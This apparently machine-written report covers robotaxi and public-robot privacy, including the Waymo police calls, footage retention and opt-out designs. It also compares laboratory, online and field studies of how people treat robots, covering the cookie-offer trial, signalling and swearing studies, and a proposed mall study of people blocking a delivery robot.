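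In July 2026, Waymo called the police about two 15-year-old passengers in San Mateo, California. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that the company disabled the car after its systems detected their behaviour. Police said they had received a report of possibly intoxicated passengers and a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle, and they made a high-risk stop. The guns were toys that fired water beads, according to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026). The police released the teenagers to their parents, and any charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

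Bruce Schneier, a security expert whom Neuman interviewed, compares the cabin cameras to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. This supports some monitoring, since a driver would also have noticed the guns. But a driver doesn't store a recording of every passenger. Another expert, Irina Raicu, also observes that people tend to feel a car is private when nobody else is in it. The incident also shows why an operator should tell the police how certain it is, since "They may be holding toy guns" could lead to a much safer response than "They have a firearm."

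Deleting footage protects passengers but can also protect a thief. TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026) reports that a burglar used a Waymo in January 2026 to leave a San Francisco yoga studio with stolen clothes. According to Carscoops, Waymo had deleted the video from inside the car by the time the police contacted the company. Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before sharing video, and Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that several Arizona investigations stalled without the footage. A company can reduce this conflict by preserving a specific clip as soon as the police ask for it, then handing it over only when they produce a warrant or court order.

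Passers-by can't judge how robotaxi companies share video with the authorities unless the companies publish figures. Neuman notes that Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025, but that total combines Waymo with all of Google's other services. A useful report would list requests for robotaxi video separately and show how many came with a warrant. It would also show how often the company reported someone without a request.

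### What the agent should do

Researchers and companies have tried several ways to give people more control, but have seldom tested whether they work for the public.

| Behaviour | What anyone has tried or tested |
|---|---|
| Process images and sound locally | The church robot did this, but nobody measured whether it reassured visitors |
| Delete recordings quickly | Companies delete some footage, but its effect on public trust is untested |
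| Show when the agent is recording | The airport team wore signs, but didn't measure how many people noticed |
| Don't greet people who turn away | Untested in these field studies |
| Let people opt out on the spot | Researchers have designed a system for cameras, but not tested it on public robots |

Local processing means the robot's own computer, or one beside it, analyses the images and sound. If an agent needs a language model on a distant server, it can turn speech into text locally and send only the words. The text can still contain private details, so the agent should leave out names and phone numbers that the answer doesn't require.

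The longer a company keeps a robot's video, the more people a leak or a police request could expose. A robot that passes 300 people an hour for ten hours a day films 3,000 a day. If the company keeps the video for 30 days, it holds 90,000 appearances, some of them by the same people. If it keeps only the last ten minutes, it holds about 50. The robot can save those ten minutes when it hits something, someone attacks it, or a person asks for help, and overwrite them otherwise. European guidelines on video surveillance suggest deleting most footage within a few days and call for a stronger justification for keeping any longer than 72 hours.

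A robot should visibly indicate whether it is only using its camera to navigate or also saving the video. It could show a steady white light for the first and a red light with the word "Recording" for the second. It should also show when a remote operator is watching, and give the same information aloud to anyone who asks.

To avoid bothering people, a talking robot could stay silent until somebody speaks to it, or stops nearby and faces it for two or three seconds. It should say nothing to people who walk past or turn away, and if someone doesn't answer its first greeting, it shouldn't try again. A screen can invite people the robot hasn't greeted to ask a question. Because a blind visitor might not know that the robot is there, it could make a quiet, regular sound that needs no reply. A trial could compare this approach with greeting everybody, and count the people who get help and those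 who move away.

Opting out of being recorded should not require people to give up more privacy than they are trying to protect. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a camera system that blurs bystanders when they signal for it to do so, without recognising their faces. An older system, Cardea, used facial recognition to look up each person's preference, which required a database of the faces of people who wanted privacy.

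A public robot could respond to "Don't record me" or a raised palm by blurring that person and saying aloud that it has done so. It could also display its number and the time, so that people who object later can ask the operator to delete their footage by citing "Robot 14, 3:10 pm" instead of sending a photograph. Someone who has just injured another person shouldn't be able to erase the evidence this way, so the operator can keep the relevant clip, tell that person why, and still remove everyone else from the footage.

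## Where laboratory, online and field results differ

A few research teams have studied how people treat robots by running nearly the same experiment twice, once online with recruited participants and once in a public building. Comparing the results helps show which findings an operator can rely on and which it needs to check on site.

### The same cookie on screen and in person

The most informative comparison comes from *Too good to be true*, the trial in which people stole a robot's cookies. Benjamin Lebrun, Andrew Vonasch and Christoph Bartneck tested whether people distrust an offer that seems too generous. A man in his twenties, or a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, claimed to have cookies left over from a meal with friends and offered one. In half the cases, the speaker also offered $2 to anyone who ate it. The researchers expected the money to make people imagine a hidden catch,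 which they call a phantom cost.

For the online half, the researchers recruited 481 Americans, who saw a photograph, read the offer and clicked to say whether they would eat the cookie. For the other half, the man or the robot called out to people walking through university buildings in New Zealand, who learned that it was a study only after they had decided. The researchers excluded people with dietary restrictions and those who guessed that it was a study, among others, which left 466 people online and 224 in person. The table shows how many of them accepted.

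| Who made the offer | Online, cookie | Online, cookie and $2 | In person, cookie | In person, cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 26% | 12% | 65% | 24% |
| Robot | 53% | 40% | 61% | 30% |

People distrusted the money both online and in the field, since adding $2 lowered acceptance in every case. Online, they were at least twice as likely to accept the robot's offer as the man's, but in person there was no significant difference.

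This change comes from the man's results, because acceptance of the robot's offers did not differ significantly between the two settings. Online, 54% of those who read the man's offer mentioned a rule against taking food from strangers, compared with 5% of those who met him. People may forget such a rule when a friendly student holds out a box. But the two groups also differed in other ways. The online participants had an average age of 38 and imagined being on a walk, while those in person were nearly all students on their own campus. New Zealanders may also trust strangers more than Americans do.

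Researchers can't correct for the difference by adjusting online results by a fixed amount. In the earlier American research that this trial partly repeats, more people accepted a plain cookie from a stranger online (55%) than in person (39%), the opposite of this trial's result. As in this trial, money put people off in both settings.

### What happened only in person

The acceptance rates cover only people who responded to the offer. Another 388 people noticed the robot calling to them but kept walking, compared with 17 who noticed the man and kept walking. The researchers didn't count people who wore headphones or never looked up, because those people might not have heard.

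If ignoring an offer counts as refusing it, about 10% of people accepted the robot's offers (52 of 504) and 38% accepted the man's (48 of 125). The online participants had seemed to prefer the robot, but they could not walk past it. Some of the 388 people who ignored the robot may not have realised that it was talking to them, and others may have felt no need to be polite to a machine. Three people fled from it, and some made detours of more than ten metres.

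Twenty-one people stole cookies, although nobody stole the money. Nine touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button, which an operator would not have known to cover from the acceptance rates alone. In total, up to 30 people misbehaved, or about 6% of those who noticed the robot. Nobody mistreated the man. Some people were also friendlier to the robot than the online form allowed. They asked its name, and one man came back several times a day to greet it, even after he learned that it wasn't autonomous.

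### Other comparisons

In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a mobile robot's signals. The robot announced a turn, asked for attention or reported a fault, either with coloured lights or through a small humanoid on top that spoke and gestured. The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and 139 who watched the real robot in a Munich science museum. People understood 65% of the messages online but only 35% in the museum. Guessing among the six possible answers would have scored about 17%.

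Speech and gestures worked better than lights overall and lost less of their effectiveness in the museum. Across both settings, 77% of people understood that the robot was about to turn when it spoke and pointed, compared with 33% when it used lights. The robot would probably be even harder to understand on a pavement, because the museum visitors had agreed to take part, stood in an enclosed area and heard a sound at the start and end of each message. A hidden operator also controlled the robot.

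Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025), in *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, had a robot make a mistake, such as bumping into a table, and then stay silent, say something like "Oops" or swear. In two online studies, with 76 students and 98 other Americans, people rated the robot as warmer and more competent when it spoke, but swearing made them more uncomfortable. The researchers then had the robot hand gift bags to 52 people in a campus library. As in the online studies, it seemed funnier and more relatable when it spoke, but it did not seem significantly friendlier.

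The extra discomfort that online viewers felt at swearing did not appear in the library. About 35% of people felt uncomfortable after the robot swore, 41% after it said "Oops" and 33% after it said nothing. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, all of whom had chosen to approach the robot. The researchers had also dropped the religious oath that bothered online viewers most. A larger trial might still find that swearing upsets people in person.

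In laboratories, people reliably react when a robot makes a mistake, so software could use their reactions to detect errors. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this finding with a robot that made coffee in a university hallway for three weeks. Its 49 users reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but they also smiled, talked and looked away for reasons unrelated to any error. After 44% of the errors, users tried to help the robot with their hands, which sometimes caused another error because the robot couldn't recognise the help.

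Some differences between settings may shrink with practice. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites one study in which people let a robot come closer in person than in virtual reality, and another in which such differences shrank over time.

In the cookie, signalling and swearing studies, comparisons between two versions of the same robot mostly gave similar results across settings. The figures for how many people accepted an offer or understood a message were less consistent, and so was the comparison between a robot and a person. Three pairs of studies are too few to establish a rule, and none tested a remedy for abuse.

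### Why the results differ

Laboratory volunteers have agreed to cooperate before they meet the robot. Koike and colleagues point out that researchers often recruit people from their own university or pay them, which gives them similar motives. Stiber and colleagues note that laboratory participants also can't easily walk away or spend the session on their phones. Even the children who blocked the angry robot in a laboratory did so after an adult had encouraged them.

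Laboratory studies suppress abuse because most people behave better when a researcher is watching, and an ethics board is unlikely to let participants risk injury by attacking a heavy machine. Politeness may also wear off. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) reports that fewer people stood up immediately when a robot prompted them in the second session than in the first, and suggests that people may be politer to a robot they have just met, or that they had lost interest. Field studies suppress some abuse too. In the cookie trial, experimenters stopped the people who kept touching the robot, so nobody knows how far they would have gone. Consent signs can also change behaviour before an encounter begins.

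Many laboratory sessions involve one participant at a time, but people often meet public robots in groups. Interactions with the guide robot in the Osaka mall involved more than two people on average. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a talking coffee robot that ran in a university building for 12 days. Groups placed 46% of its 148 orders. The robot picked up a median of 43 words per group order and 6 per solo order, but it couldn't tell who was speaking. When five friends placed five orders within 16 minutes, it started a new conversation for each one. A lone participant also has nobody to show off to, whereas children in groups copy and encourage each other's abuse.

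Novelty wears off after the first few encounters. The coffee robot answered a median of six customer remarks on first visits and 0.5 on return visits, though three regulars made 22 of the 40 return visits, so the second figure largely reflects their habits. One returning customer told the robot to stop speaking and then switched off its loudspeaker, but the software kept producing replies that nobody could hear. In the hallway study, about 71% of returning users stopped filming the robot.

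Novelty can make a short trial overstate or understate mistreatment. A trial of a few days may catch many people who poke a robot once out of curiosity, but it ends before many others have learned that the robot always gives way. Short field studies have this problem as much as laboratory ones. Novelty can also distort sales figures. *Long-Term, Store-Front Robotics* (2024) describes research by Reimann in which a robot in a shop attracted people who had not intended to buy wine, and customers' behaviour differed from their survey answers.

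Hidden operators prevent failures that a real product would have. In the cookie trial, a person listened to what people said and chose the robot's replies. The guide robot in Osaka had no such help and ran into trouble in about two-thirds of its conversations. The coffee robot recognised returning customers on only 16 of 40 visits, because it relied on their email addresses and many typed new or false ones. A hidden operator could have recognised their faces. People have less reason to get frustrated with a robot that has a hidden operator, so studies that use one may underestimate how often people would shout at the finished product or hit it.

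People who avoid robots rarely volunteer for studies about them. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction and found that participants tend to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. Working outside the laboratory doesn't guarantee a broader sample. Students made up 97% of the people in the in-person cookie results, and the coffee robot didn't serve anyone who refused to be recorded. The two studies probably missed people who dislike both robots and cameras.

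### What publication hides

Liang and colleagues argue that academic publishing gives researchers little reason to report negative results, so teams repeat each other's mistakes. Their checklist for public deployments covers 48 topics, grouped by stage (before, during or after deployment) and by whether they concern the robot, the people or the public site. They based it on their own experience and interviews with six other experts. Researchers can use it to prepare for problems, but it does not show how often each one occurs.

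Liang and colleagues describe a deployment in which more people came than expected, which made the robot move more, and after several hours one of its motors overheated. They say problems like this happen in every deployment but don't always reach the final report. In the same deployment, people stayed in the building longer on a rainy day. The helpers wrote this down because a checklist had reminded the team to document unusual events. Without that note, someone analysing the data later might have thought the robot was holding people's attention.

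The checklist also covers the welfare of the people who run the robot. Liang and colleagues advise them to take breaks, stay safe and prepare for violence from bystanders. They decided against a separate column on researchers' welfare because the right precautions depend so much on the person. A team could still set a few rules for everybody, such as who may end a session, where to retreat, and that nobody should risk injury to save the robot. It should also publish how often staff had to step in, because a trial can look peaceful if an attendant keeps preventing trouble.

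If staff refuse to host a robot, there is no field trial to publish. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes two workplaces where this nearly happened. One, a student services centre at a British university, had agreed to host the researchers' talking robot in January 2024, but new managers withdrew the approval shortly before the start. The researchers spent months rebuilding the relationship. They showed staff videos of the robot and every dialogue it might have, and explained that they needed only a table. The study took place just before the next academic year.

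At a Scottish charity for refugees and asylum seekers, staff first turned down the robot because they had never seen it working and couldn't imagine it beside them at a busy drop-in service. They became more positive after a demonstration but asked the researchers to put it in the lounge instead. A manager suggested that it could enrol people in English courses, but staff were reluctant to give the researchers access to their database. They settled on having it explain in several languages how to use a free bicycle scheme.

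Both workplaces eventually accepted the robot, so even this account of failure leaves out places where researchers gave up. Published field results probably come mainly from sites where staff welcomed or at least tolerated the robot. Staff who resent a robot may be slower to free it when it gets stuck or to protect it from abuse. Researchers could reveal this bias by reporting how many sites they approached, how many refused and why.

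### The case for the laboratory

Field studies often can't show what caused a result. Pineda and colleagues alternated between a chatty robot and one that mostly discussed the order, switching about every two days. After they excluded three days because of their own set-up errors, all the remaining chatty days fell in the first two weeks, and the third week had only the other version. The chatty robot had a median of 13.5 orders a day and the other had 8, but the difference might be because customers had lost interest by the third week. The researchers had also planned to compare two appeals for donations, but too few people donated to do so.

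For *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), five researchers said that field studies were necessary but complained of unsuitable sites, unreliable hardware, high costs and participants whose unexpected behaviour could be dangerous. Laboratories avoid many of these problems. *Multimodal Interaction and Intention Communication for Industrial Robots* (2025) argues that laboratories let researchers measure real behaviour precisely, isolate the factors that influence it and repeat the experiment.

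Serious abuse is also too rare for most field trials to test remedies for it. Suppose people hit a robot in 2% of encounters and a remedy halves this. Researchers would need about 2,300 encounters with the remedy and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a laboratory, if they could prompt half of their participants to block a robot and a remedy halved that figure, about 55 people in each group would be enough. Researchers can't ethically get more cases in the field by provoking strangers to attack a robot, since someone could get hurt. In a laboratory, they can script the abuse and use a light robot that is unlikely to injure anyone.

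### A study that combines both

A combined study could compare a robot that asks once to get past and then waits silently with the same robot repeating the same words every ten seconds. Waiting silently might work better, because some people find a robot's protests funny. The main outcome would be the share of blockages that last more than 30 seconds after the first request.

In the first stage, 60 adults in a laboratory would load a locker while standing in the robot's way, with half meeting each version. The researchers would check whether people understand the request, whether they think the silent robot has broken down, and whether the robot stays safe when someone leans on it. They could test the wording beforehand with videos filmed from a passer-by's point of view, as *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) does to match online studies to real encounters. The laboratory stage would reveal faults in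 the design, but the researchers couldn't use it to predict how strangers will behave.

In the second stage, the robot would make real deliveries in a shopping mall for 12 weeks, with no hidden operator. Each hour, a computer would choose one of the two versions at random, so that both would run throughout the trial and neither would benefit more from the robot's novelty. Everyone nearby would meet the same version, which matters because people learn from watching each other. The researchers would also report results from the first two weeks separately.

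Position sensors could time each blockage without recording faces, and count everyone who walks through, including people who keep away from the robot. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026) used a similar measure, the number of passers-by who stopped, to compare normal trading in a bedding shop with two robot set-ups. The mall trial should likewise include some hours without a robot, to show whether people avoid the corridor when one is there.

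If 40% of blockages last more than 30 seconds with repeated requests and 25% do with a single request, about 150 blockages per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Blockages within the same hour may be similar, for instance because the same children cause them, so 300 per version would be safer. At ten blockages a day, collecting all 600 would take 60 days, or 12 five-day weeks.

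An attendant would watch both versions from the same distance and step in as soon as anyone hit the robot or was at risk of injury. If the attendant ended a blockage, the researchers would count it as lasting more than 30 seconds, so that this help couldn't make either version look better. They would also record hits, completed deliveries and the time staff spent on the robot, although the trial would be too small to show whether either version prevents violence. Staff would agree to the trial beforehand and could pause the robot at any time, and the researchers would include every pause and excluded day in the published results. If the silent robot did better only with the laboratory volunteers, operators would have no reason to adopt it.
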